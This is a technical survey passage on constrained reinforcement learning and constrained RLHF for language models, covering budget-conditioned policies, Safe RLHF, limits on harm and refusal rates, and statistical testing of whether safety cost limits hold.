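In the benchmark's own comparison of unconstrained and constrained methods, adding a multiplier to a standard learning method reduced its cost by 98% and its reward by 45% in the velocity tasks. Results varied more in the navigation tasks, where the layouts are more random. According to the paper, the results may not transfer to complex real applications, and the tasks do not fully cover the safety of people who work alongside robots.

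Moghimi and Ávila Pires used 16 navigation and 6 velocity tasks. For each task, they trained five agents that differed only in random seed and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes.

### The price in reward

In CarGoal1, a simulated car drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared their method with four reduced versions, all at a budget of 25, to find out which parts of it matter. The last column is the share of episodes over budget multiplied by their average overshoot.

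| Constraint | Running cost in state | Training budgets | Return | Cost | Episodes over budget | Expected excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess (full method) | yes | random | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 0.6 |
| Excess | yes | one | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 0.06 |
| Mean | yes | random | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 7.6 |
| Mean | yes | one | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 9.3 |
| Mean | no | one | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 6.7 |

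The full method's return is 9% lower than that of the version in the last row, which has neither the running cost nor the utility constraint. However, it exceeds the budget about a third as often, and its expected excess is less than a tenth as large. Training for a single budget reduces the return by a further 10%, but the agent then rarely exceeds the budget. Moghimi and Ávila Pires prefer random budgets because the return is higher and the average cost is still below 25. The single-budget version is better for a designer who cares mainly about individual bad runs.

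The full method loses much more return in some other tasks. In PointPush2, where a small robot pushes a box, it has a return of 6.3, while the version in the last row has a return of 14.9 and still keeps its average cost below 25. In the circle tasks, the full method loses little or no return. Across the twelve goal, button and push tasks, it exceeds the budget in 8% to 21% of episodes, compared with 29% to 52% for the version in the last row.

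Tightening the limit on the mean cost is a simpler way to get safer behaviour. With a limit of 5 instead of 25, the version in the last row of the table has a return of 35.5 in CarGoal1 and an average cost of 5.6, a higher return than the full method at about half the cost. By Markov's inequality, at most 22% of its episodes can have a cost of 25 or more, but the true share may be far lower. Moghimi and Ávila Pires report this share only for agents with a limit of 25, so it is unclear which approach prevents more of these high-cost episodes in this task.

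Tightening the limit on the mean cost does not always work as well as the full method. In PointGoal2, a limit of 15 on the mean gives a return of 2.0 at a cost of 14.0, while the full method gives a return of 10.2 at a cost of 15.4. Results under a limit on the mean can also vary more between seeds. In PointGoal1, the 95% confidence interval for the average cost across the five seeds is 26.2 ± 20.7, compared with 12.0 ± 0.6 for the full method.

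At a budget of 0, the two constraints are equivalent because costs are never negative. Yet when training budgets are random, the excess version achieves a return of 26.2 in CarGoal1 and the mean version achieves 4.5. This difference must come from the learning process, perhaps from what the shared network learns under the other budgets.

### Comparison with older methods

Moghimi and Ávila Pires also compared their method with seven existing ones, after tuning the settings of each. Among the existing methods that kept their average cost below 25 in CarGoal1, the highest return was 18.7. Their method matched or outperformed all seven in the velocity tasks and beat them by a large margin in the navigation tasks.

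Little of the lead in CarGoal1 comes from the utility constraint, since the version with neither the constraint nor the running cost returned 36.7. All five versions in the table use a critic that predicts whole distributions and learn from the rewards of ten steps at a time. The older methods used neither technique, and Moghimi and Ávila Pires acknowledge that this may have put those methods at a disadvantage.

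### Choosing the budget after training

Because one agent can act under many budgets, a designer can see how each budget affects the return before choosing one. In CarGoal1, budgets of 0, 5, 15 and 25 give returns of 26.2, 30.1, 32.2 and 33.3. Each extra unit of budget raises the return by about 0.8 between 0 and 5, 0.2 between 5 and 15, and 0.1 between 15 and 25. Lowering the budget from 25 to 5 reduces the return by 10% and the average cost by 80%. Ordinary methods would require training a new agent for every budget. The agent's flexibility is limited to budgets in the training range.

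This feature makes some of the benchmark comparisons uneven. In the velocity tasks, Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested budgets of 0, 5, 15 and 25 and reported the best one that kept the average cost below 25. They chose the budget using the same episodes that produced the published scores, which tends to make the scores slightly too high. In the navigation tasks, they used a budget of 25 throughout.

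Moghimi and Ávila Pires chose a budget of 0 for the ant, which gives a return of 3,290 at a cost of 0.9. At a budget of 25, the return is 3,089 and the ant exceeds its budget in 39.5% of episodes, though only by an average of 2.6 in those episodes. In videos, agents with a positive budget often run too fast at first, use up the budget and then slow down. Moghimi and Ávila Pires suspect that this change of gait makes the movement less stable, which would explain why a larger budget can reduce the return.

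In an additional test, training one of the seven older methods with a budget of 5 instead of 25 raised its return in the Walker2d velocity task from 2,065 to 3,023, close to the 3,057 of utility-constrained policies. In most of the 22 tasks, however, its return stayed the same or fell.

### Several limits at once

The benchmark adds different kinds of harm together into one cost. In a further experiment, Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave each kind its own running cost, critic and multiplier. They tested this on three tasks, including CarGoal2, where the car can enter hazards, touch vases or set them moving.

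| Budgets for hazards, vase contact and vase movement | Return | Hazard cost | Contact cost | Movement cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −0.3 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 25, 0, 0 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 0, 0, 25 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| 25, 0, 25 | 13.3 | 12.6 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| 15, 15, 15 | 14.2 | 6.6 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Raising one budget mainly increases the matching cost, so the user can decide which kind of harm to allow more of. The budgets also interact. Raising the budgets for hazards and vase movement together adds 13.6 to the return, while raising them separately adds 2.7 and 6.9.

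With a separate budget of 15 for each kind of harm, the agent earns a return of 14.2 at a total cost of 12.5. The agent with a single budget of 25 earns a return of 12.5 at a total cost of 17.2. However, separate budgets do not directly limit the total cost, which reaches 27.9 with a budget of 25 for each kind and exceeds the benchmark's limit.

### A running total without discounting

In the theory behind the method, developed by Ávila Pires and colleagues, the agent divides its running total by γ at every step. Moghimi and Ávila Pires leave out this division but still discount future costs, because this worked better. In CarGoal1 with a budget of 5, the agent earns a return of 30.1 without the division and 20.0 with it.

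They give two reasons for the improvement. First, the benchmark limits the undiscounted cost, so an undiscounted running total shows exactly how much of the budget is left. Second, the division inflates early costs, so the agent has to learn how to act over a much wider range of totals. After 500 steps, the division has multiplied the first cost by about 1.6 if γ = 0.999, as in the navigation tasks, and by about 150 if γ = 0.99, as in most of the velocity tasks.

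An agent's plans can become inconsistent over time if it adds undiscounted past costs to discounted future costs. Suppose that 1 unit of budget remains and that the agent expects a cost of 1.5 in 500 steps. With γ = 0.999, this cost currently counts as 0.91, so it appears to fit the budget. Its discounted value rises as it gets closer, and by the time that value exceeds the budget, it may be too late for the agent to avoid the cost.

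Moghimi and Ávila Pires have no theoretical justification for using the undiscounted total and offer no guarantee that the method as a whole finds an optimal policy. The guarantee from Ávila Pires and colleagues covers exact computation with a fixed multiplier and a discounted total, but not neural networks trained on samples while the multiplier changes.

### Sauté RL: a penalty once the budget runs out

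Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) had already added the remaining budget to the state in *Sauté RL* (short for "safety augmented"), with the stricter aim of keeping every run within its budget. Once the budget runs out, the agent receives a fixed penalty n instead of its normal reward at every remaining step. Sootla and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the optimal values converge to those for an infinite penalty. With an infinite penalty, an optimal policy never exceeds the budget if that is possible.

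This method needs no multiplier. It changes only the environment, so it works with almost any learning algorithm. In a pendulum swing-up task, Sootla and colleagues combined it with three algorithms and tested each with five seeds and 100 runs per seed. Every run stayed within the budget, whereas methods that limit the mean exceeded it in some runs. In a harder driving task from Safety Gym, a few runs still exceeded the budget, and in some others the agent prioritized safety so heavily that it earned much less reward.

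The user can change the budget after training here as well. Agents trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than agents trained only with a budget of 60.

The penalty needs some tuning. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget in a double-pendulum task, but values of 10,000 and above increased it again, probably for numerical reasons. As with a chance constraint, the penalty does not depend on the size of a breach. In benchmark tests, Sauté RL's average cost exceeded its budget of 25 in 6 of the 16 navigation tasks. Sootla and colleagues did not address problems with several constraints, and their method does not prevent violations during training.

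### Penalties that grow with the excess

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) makes the penalty depend on the cost. Its basic version subtracts λ times the accumulated cost from the reward when that cost first exceeds the budget, and λ times each cost after that. Moghimi and Ávila Pires point out that this makes the reward change abruptly when the accumulated cost crosses the budget, which is hard for a critic to learn.

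Another version charges only for the excess and has no such jump. It uses the same charges that turned the expected excess into an ordinary expected cost in the discussion of running totals. Jiang and colleagues show that a policy that is optimal under this penalty also has the highest return among all policies whose expected excess is at most some number β, where

β ≤ (best return without a limit − best return with no excess)/λ.

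They describe this as a conditional value-at-risk constraint, but the threshold is fixed, so it is a limit on the expected excess.

In the earlier two-round problem, the two best returns are 6 and 5.25, so a penalty of λ = 3 guarantees an expected excess of at most 0.25. But a designer who wants exactly 0.25 cannot get it by adjusting the penalty alone, because the expected excess jumps from 0.5 to 0 at λ = 1.5.

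Utility-constrained policies adjust λ automatically and, like the method of Stooke and colleagues, use separate critics for reward and cost. A critic that predicts only the mean of the charges would be enough for the expected excess, though. Predicting the whole distribution should be more useful if a designer wants to try other functions of the total cost without designing new charges for each. Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested only the excess and the mean.

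### Limits on conditional value-at-risk and other alternatives

Lee and colleagues limit the conditional value-at-risk of single steps, so their agent does not need a running total. An outer loop adjusts the threshold t and the multipliers, and any standard learning algorithm can train the policy between adjustments. Lee and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, using a neural network for the policy adds only a small duality gap, which depends on how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy. There is no comparable result for utility-constrained policies, but the utility constraint applies to the whole run rather than to single steps.

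Limiting the conditional value-at-risk of the total cost requires extra information in the state. Sootla and colleagues tested such a limit as an approximation to keeping every run within budget. The approximation failed in a robot-arm task. In two driving tasks it was somewhat competitive with Sauté RL, but a significant number of runs still exceeded the budget.

Of the methods discussed here, the one by Cordiano and colleagues has the strongest guarantee. Its constraint limits the probability of ever leaving a safe set. They add a record of past violations to the state, as well as the current discount factor, which is needed because the objective is discounted and the constraint is not. In theory, this resolves the mismatch that Moghimi and Ávila Pires accept for practical reasons. However, the method needs a model of the system, and its guarantee covers only the exact algorithm. For continuous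 states, they approximate the solution with neural networks, an approach they tested on one numerical example.

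## Constraining a language model during fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If a single score covers both helpfulness and safety, developers must fix the trade-off between them in advance. Constrained training instead uses one model to score how helpful a response is and a *cost model* to score how harmful it is. It then maximises helpfulness while keeping the average harm score within a limit.

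Adding the cost model turns fine-tuning into a constrained Markov decision process, as *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) points out. The state is the prompt x and the action is the whole response y. The run ends after this one action, so the return is r(x,y), the total cost is c(x,y), and the policy needs no running total.

### The best policy when drift has a price

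Training usually also penalises drift from a *reference model*, typically the language model as it was before this stage. The penalty is a weight τ times the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the new model's responses. For one prompt and a fixed multiplier λ, the policy π should therefore maximise

Σ π(y|x) [r(x,y) − λc(x,y) − τ ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

To find the best policy, define

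π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x,y) − λc(x,y))/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r − λc and substituting the result into the objective leaves

τ ln Z(x) − τ × (divergence of π from π_λ).

A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two policies are the same. So π_λ is the unique best policy.

Suppose τ = 1 and a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely at first. One has reward 2 and cost 1, and the other has reward 1 and cost 0. The probability of the costly response, which is also the expected cost, is then

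exp(2 − λ) / (exp(2 − λ) + exp(1)) = 1/(1 + exp(λ − 1)).

Without a penalty on cost, this is 0.73. A limit of 0.2 requires exp(λ − 1) = 4, so λ = 1 + ln 4 = 2.39.

In the example of the machine that can break, policies were tied even at the right multiplier. In fine-tuning, the drift penalty works like the entropy bonus described earlier. Each λ has exactly one best policy, and the expected cost falls smoothly as λ rises, so finding the right multiplier is enough to solve the problem.

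### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) describe their method as the first to combine constrained reinforcement learning with human feedback. They started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that gave harmful responses to about half of their test prompts. Crowdworkers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation or self-harm. They also ranked responses to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Workers agreed on 69% of the helpfulness rankings and 67% of the harmlessness rankings, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall ranking.

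The cost model learned from both the rankings and the safety labels, so it gives harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the mean cost instead, to at most 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. During training, they applied the usual kind of update to the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive.

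In each round, they collected new responses and rankings, retrained the reward and cost models, and fine-tuned the language model again. From the second round on, they added prompts that had drawn harmful responses from the current model. After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model's Elo score, a rating based on human judges' pairwise comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness.

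The constraint can't explain all of the improvement, because each round also added new data. A better test of the multiplier is the comparison with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but GPT-4 still judged the improvements smaller than those of Safe RLHF. According to the formula for π_λ, a fixed weight equal to the optimal λ should work just as well. Either the seven weights missed that value, or adjusting λ during training helped the network learn.

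*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same update to models that also read images, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty.

### Calculating the multiplier before training

Adjusting λ during training takes a lot of compute because the language model has to keep adapting to it. The formula for π_λ lets a developer estimate the expected cost of the best policy for a given λ without any training. The developer samples responses from the reference model, scores them, weights each by exp((r − λc)/τ), and takes the weighted average cost. The derivative of the expected cost with respect to λ is −1/τ times the variance of the cost within a prompt, averaged over prompts. Because this derivative is never positive, bisection can find the λ at which the expected cost meets its limit.

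In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this with 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They required the new model to beat the reference model's average safety score by a set margin, computed λ for eight margins between −1.4 and 5.4, and fine-tuned a model with each λ. The measured improvements were close to the predicted ones, and the models nearly satisfied the constraints.

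The estimate can use only responses that the reference model produces. If the best safe response to a prompt has a probability of 0.001, a sample of 128 responses misses it 88% of the time. The formula also assumes that training can reach any distribution over responses. A neural network can represent only some of them, and the problem is generally not concave in its weights, so training may not reach π_λ.

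The formula also allows a developer to split training into two stages. Since

exp((r − λc)/τ) = exp(r/τ) × exp(−λc/τ),

one can first train for helpfulness and then, using the result as the new reference model, for safety. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) proves that the optimal policy is the same as when training for both at once.

Safety can also be the objective, with helpfulness as the constraint. In an experiment with two candidate responses per prompt, *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) maximises safety while requiring a minimum average helpfulness score. The reference policy fell short of this minimum by 0.239. The constrained policy fell short by 0.0006 on the training data and met the minimum on the test data.

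Once λ is known, fine-tuning is not strictly necessary. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, draw several responses from an unchanged model and output the one with the highest r − λc. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, they calculated λ = 0.6. Smaller values broke the limit on expected cost, and larger ones met it but gave up more helpfulness than necessary. Of the methods they tested that leave the model's weights unchanged, this one performed best, but Safe RLHF still achieved a better combination of helpfulness and harmlessness.

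### Limiting both harm and refusals

A model that refuses every request meets any limit on harm. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, therefore sets separate 10% limits on the rate of harmful assistance and the rate of refusing harmless requests. Han fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that reads text and images, and tested it on 1,037 prompts designed to draw out harmful responses.

The training algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. Its standard form subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel the effect of the multiplier λ. Suppose a harmful response to a dangerous request receives a reward of −λ and a harmless one receives 1. A group with one response of each kind has rewards of 0 and 1 when λ = 0, and −4 and 1 when λ = 4. Standardisation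 turns both pairs into −1 and +1, so the higher penalty has no effect. In Han's experiments with this version, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, yet the harm rate was 10.2%, compared with 8.9% without any limits.

To fix this, Han standardises reward and cost separately before multiplying the cost by λ, a method taken from *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026). Han also corrects the harm and refusal scores, because the scoring model greatly overestimated how often the language model refused. The table gives averages over three training runs.

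| Training | Harmful responses | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits, uncorrected scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits, corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The refusal rates come from only 100 prompts, so the increase from 1.3% to 4.0% amounts to about three responses. On a larger set of 400 harmless prompts, the rate was at most 2%. The safety gain was greater on HADES, a benchmark of image-based attacks that was not used in training. Harmful responses there fell from 28.9% to 12.8%.

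The limits apply to the training prompts, so the harm rate on new prompts can differ. In another comparison, harm limits of 20%, 10% and 5% led to rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% on the test prompts. Tighter limits made the model safer, but a developer could not have predicted the final rate from the limit.

### Preventing over-optimisation of a reward model

A reward model only approximates what people want, so beyond some point, responses that score higher are worse. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023 using a constraint to stop training at that point. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version of their method with one reward model. The developer first trains models to maximise the reward model's score, without penalising drift from the reference model, and checks them against a more trusted "gold" model to find the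 score at which quality peaks. The final training run minimises drift while aiming for that score.

The best policy is now proportional to π_ref × exp(λr), so choosing a target score replaces choosing the drift weight τ. The multiplier λ can range from −1 to 1. A negative value, which would be a mistake in an ordinary cost limit, pushes the score back down after the model overshoots the target. The main difficulty is finding the target, since a developer who could freely query a reliable gold model could train on it directly.

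A constraint can also protect a goal that is harder to improve than the others. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* trains models on school mathematics problems, with correctness as a constraint, alongside easier goals such as short output. A model with 7 billion parameters answered 88.7% of problems correctly, compared with 76.8% under GDPO, which combines several goals without such a constraint. An older multiplier method reached 89.1%, but its outputs were longer and it also had to train a critic.

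### What an average over prompts hides

Suppose a model's responses have a cost of −1 on 90% of prompts and +9 on the other 10%. The average cost is zero, so the model would meet the limit from the first round of Safe RLHF, although its expected excess above zero is 0.9. The same pattern can occur under a lower limit. Costs of −4 on 90% of prompts and +6 on 10% average −3, which meets the limit of the later rounds, but the expected excess above zero is still 0.6.

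A single limit across prompts also tends to allow harm where the reward model scores it highest. Suppose the earlier example with two responses had a second, equally common prompt, for which the costly response has a reward of 4 instead of 2. Keeping the average cost at 0.2 now requires λ = 3.68, and the model gives the costly response to the first prompt 6% of the time and to the second 34% of the time. This is worrying because a complete answer to a dangerous question can score highly for helpfulness, and an attacker can also choose to send only the second prompt.

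*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses uncertainty in the estimated cost. Its method trains a candidate model on one part of the data and uses the rest to compute a high-probability upper bound on unsafe behaviour. If the bound is too high, the method returns no model. This reduces the risk of accepting an unsafe model because its estimated cost happens to be low, but if the bound is on an average, safe responses can still offset harmful ones.

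*Every Sample Counts* (2026) instead applies the limit to each training example separately, so a good result on one example can't make up for a violation on another. It uses supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from given responses rather than sampling its own.

Another option is to limit the expected excess, which is easy here because the whole response is a single action. Replacing c with max(c − b, 0) in the formula for π_λ gives the best policy for each multiplier. Harmless responses no longer offset harmful ones, but the limit still applies to an average over prompts, so it can permit more harm on some prompts than on others. In a conversation with several turns, limiting the total harm would again require a running total. Safe RLHF covered only single-turn exchanges.

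### Training on the worst responses

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with their dominance constraint, which measures how far the model's cost distribution improves on that of the reference model. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters three times under each of seven weightings of that distribution. The cost model used in training classified 55% of the reference model's responses as safe, compared with 93% after Safe RLHF and 97% under a constraint weighted towards the worst responses, as in conditional value-at-risk. The latter model was less helpful than the Safe RLHF model and had a higher average cost, but its cost in the tail was lower.

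Two smoother weightings, which emphasise high costs without ignoring lower ones, gave 96% safe responses and about the same helpfulness as Safe RLHF. One of them was also compared with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini rated its responses less harmful in 28% of cases, more harmful in 20%, and equally harmful in the rest. With equal weights on the whole distribution, the method did no better than Safe RLHF. Emphasising high costs therefore seems to matter more than comparing whole distributions, though the advantage is modest.

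Other methods put the tail in the objective instead of in a constraint. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) maximises the average reward of the worst responses and needs a separate model for each choice of what share counts as "worst". *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model that takes this share as an input. Its main experiments used a model with only 70 million parameters. The table shows average safety scores on one benchmark, where higher is better.

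| Model | Worst 20% of responses | Worst 80% of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Trained on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Adjustable share | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training on the worst 90% is close to training on the mean, and it left the worst fifth of responses much less safe. Training on the worst 10% did not hurt performance on this benchmark, but it did on another, where the task was to write positive film reviews. There it scored 0.79 on the worst 80% of responses, compared with 0.89 for training on the worst 90%.

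All these methods learn from responses the model produces during training, and very bad ones may rarely appear. If a harmful response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and each training step uses 512 responses, it appears about once every 20 steps. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses this by sampling low-reward responses more often, so that the model is trained more on avoiding them.

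### Use in released models

The Peking University team that developed Safe RLHF released its data and code, and its Beaver models have become a common baseline. Huang and colleagues, for example, compare their models with Beaver-7B. But these are research models, and the main experiments described here used language models with at most about 7 billion parameters.

Dai and colleagues mention Meta's Llama 2 as an example of the alternative, in which developers weight different goals by hand. They also note that OpenAI and Anthropic used prompts from adversarial testing during fine-tuning, which does not require a constraint. These studies do not establish whether any commercial laboratory has trained a released model under an explicit limit on expected harm or on the tail of its distribution.

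## Testing whether the limit holds

A trained policy can break its limit even when the theory behind it is sound, because training is approximate and the real environment may not match the theory's assumptions. The developer therefore has to run the finished policy many times and compare the results with the limit.

### Deciding what to measure

Before the first run, the tester should write down the quantity being tested, the limit, the length of a run and the distribution of starting states. The policy should stay fixed during the test, because an oscillating multiplier can make policies from nearby training cycles behave very differently.

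The quantity tested has to match the guarantee the developer needs. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns against reading a theorem about expected or chance-constrained behaviour as a guarantee that no run will violate the limit. The random policy in the one-state example meets its limit on average, but 28% of its runs exceed it. A tester who chooses the quantity after seeing the results can often find one that passes.

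### How many runs

If each run breaches the limit with probability p, then n independent runs contain no breach with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to exp(−pn), so the bound is about

ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 runs without a breach, the breach rate could therefore still be 0.3%. At that rate, a fleet of robots that makes 100,000 runs a year would break the limit 300 times a year. The table gives the bound for other results.

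| Breaches found | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 0.30% | 0.030% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.47% | 0.047% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 1.05% | 0.105% |

To show with 95% confidence that a policy violates its constraint in at most 1% of runs, a tester needs 299 runs without a violation. For a limit of 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995. The runs must be independent, so a thousand drives on the same rainy afternoon provide much less evidence about other weather.

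Clean runs give weaker evidence about the expected excess, because a rare run can add a lot to it. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, each with an undiscounted cost of at most 1, and the limit is 25. A run can then exceed the limit by as much as 975, so 1,000 clean runs are compatible with an expected excess of 0.3% × 975 ≈ 2.9.

When a limit on the mean binds, the optimal policy's expected cost equals the limit, so its measured average will be slightly above the limit in about half of all tests. For the machine that can break, the cost has a standard deviation of about 0.65, and 1,000 runs give a 95% interval of ±0.04. If the engineer trains the policy to a limit of 1.42 instead of 1.5, the whole interval will lie below 1.5 in about 97% of tests. The return falls at a rate of 2.89 per repair as the limit is lowered, so this margin reduces it by only 0.23.

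### Reporting the distribution

A report should give the mean cost, the share of runs over the limit, the expected excess, a high quantile of the cost and the cost of the worst run. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also plot the whole distribution of costs. Their plot for CarGoal1 shows that the agent with a limit on its mean cost sometimes exceeds twice its budget.

Estimates of the tail depend on only a few runs. With 1,000 runs, the average of the worst 1% uses ten of them, and the average of the worst 0.1% uses one. If the limit applies to the tail, a smaller tail requires more runs.

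### One agent or many

A thousand runs of one trained agent can establish how that agent behaves, but they give little evidence about how a retrained agent would behave, because all the runs share the same training data, the same random seed and any mistake the agent learned.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires calculated confidence intervals from the averages of their five agents instead of treating the 5,000 episodes as independent. For PointGoal1 under a limit on the mean, the interval of ±20.7 implies a standard deviation of about 17 between the agents' averages. Testing each agent for a million episodes would hardly narrow the interval.

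Five retrained agents are also too few to rule out occasional failures. If all five meet the limit, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of trainings that produce an agent that violates it is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. This share matters if the developer plans to retrain every month or publishes the method for others to use. A developer who will deploy one agent and never change it needs to test only that agent.

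Choosing the best of many agents requires a second test. Suppose 100 candidates all have a breach rate of 0.5%. Each has a 0.7% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a breach, so there is a 49% chance that at least one does. The engineer might then deploy that agent, believing that its breach rate is at most 0.3%. Testing the chosen agent on new runs removes this bias.

### Harm that comes late

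Discounting can make a policy that only postpones damage look safe. With γ = 0.99, a cost at step 500 is multiplied by 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which reduces it to about 0.7% of its size. A robot that skips maintenance and causes 100 collisions at step 500, each with a cost of 1, has a discounted cost of 0.66, which satisfies a limit of 1.

This failure shows up as a cost per step that rises towards the end of the run. Testers can find it by plotting the undiscounted cost against time, but only if the test runs are long enough. A test that stops after 200 steps would miss all 100 collisions.

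With γ raised to 0.999, the same collisions have a discounted cost of 61, so the agent has a reason to avoid them. Another remedy is to limit the undiscounted cost over a fixed period and include the time in the state. But discounting is appropriate if it represents a real chance that the run ends. If 1% of the remaining robots leave service at every step, only 0.7% of the original robots are still working at step 500, and the discounted cost with γ = 0.99 gives the expected number of collisions.

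### Starting states that an average hides

Suppose the machine starts in the broken state in 10% of runs, and its limit of 1.5 repairs applies to the average over all starts. A stationary policy that just meets the limit has an expected cost of 1.41 from a running start and 2.27 from a broken one. If costs are never negative, the expected cost from a starting state with probability q can be as high as b/q while the average stays within the limit b. For a state with a probability of 1%, this is 100 times the limit.

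Random sampling is a poor way to find such a state. A test of 1,000 runs includes it about ten times, and ten runs without a breach are consistent with a breach rate of up to 26%. The tester should instead start a fixed number of runs from each important state and report the results separately. With 20 starting states and n runs from each, the upper bound on the breach rate for a state with no breaches has to rise from 3/n to about 6/n for all 20 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence.

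If the limit fails from some starting states, the developer can set a separate limit for each. The state must then include a label for where the run began, so that the expected cost from each start is a linear function of the occupancy measure. Each added limit usually lowers the return. Separate limits are especially important where users or attackers can choose the starting state.

### Plans that look wrong midway

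A policy that meets its limit from the start of a run can violate the same limit if the limit is applied again halfway through. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) gives an example in which the only optimal policy does this. Chong, Miller and Adaska discuss the example in detail in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011).

With probability 1/2, the process enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states and earns nothing. Otherwise, the agent can choose between action a, which earns 10 per step, and action b, which earns 20 per step but leads to bad states 10% of the time. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

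Calculated from the start, choosing b gives an expected share of (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%, which is over the limit, so the agent has to plan on a. Once the agent reaches the choice, b would be better, and its share of 10% is below the limit. The agent can no longer end up in the region with a share of 20%, but that share still counts in the average that rules out b.

A policy can also meet a utility constraint over a whole run but exceed the limit when measured from a later state. In the two-round problem with a permitted expected excess of 0.25, the optimal policy takes the second risk half the time after a first cost. Its expected excess from that state is 0.5, twice the tolerance. A tester who starts runs there would report a failure, although the policy meets the limit it was trained for.

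One reply is that the limit has to change during the run. Chong and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the original policy remains optimal from every state it reaches if the limit there accounts for what could have happened elsewhere. In Haviv's example, the remaining limit at the choice is 5%, which rules out b. The multiplier stays the same throughout, so a planner who recalculates midway should keep using it instead of imposing the original limit again.

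*A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) makes the remaining allowance part of the state. At each step, the agent chooses an action and an allowance for every possible next state. The current cost plus the risk of these next allowances must not exceed the current allowance. For an expected excess, the risk is the average of the next allowances. In the two-round problem, the initial allowance of 0.25 becomes 0.5 if the first round incurs a cost and 0 if it doesn't.

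A changing limit can still produce strange plans. Chong and colleagues imagine a person who wants to limit the risk of going broke to 30% and has a tiny chance of winning the lottery. If that chance is below 1 in 11, the optimal plan is to squander the prize. For example, if the risk is 20% without a win and the chance of winning is 1%, even certain ruin after a win would raise the overall risk only to 20.8%, still within the limit.

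Haviv prefers a *sample-path constraint*, which requires the limit to hold with probability one. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* finds that this requirement is equivalent to a limit on the expectation for certain classes of processes, but that the two lead to different policies in many others. A sample-path constraint would stop the lottery winner from squandering the money. In Haviv's own example, however, no policy can satisfy it, because half of all runs enter the region with a share of 20%.

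Finally, Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only the consequences of decisions. Here the agent cannot influence whether it enters the bad region, so the limit should leave that region out, and b is then the best action from both points in time. This works well when luck and choice are as separate as they are here. In most problems, earlier actions affect the chance of reaching a bad region, and leaving it out of the limit would remove the agent's reason to avoid it.

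Testers can avoid this problem in practice by stating in advance whether the limit applies to the whole run from its start or again from every point. The problem also doesn't arise when the expected excess is exactly zero, because the limit then holds in every run and therefore from every state the policy can reach, provided the state includes the running total.

### Changes after training

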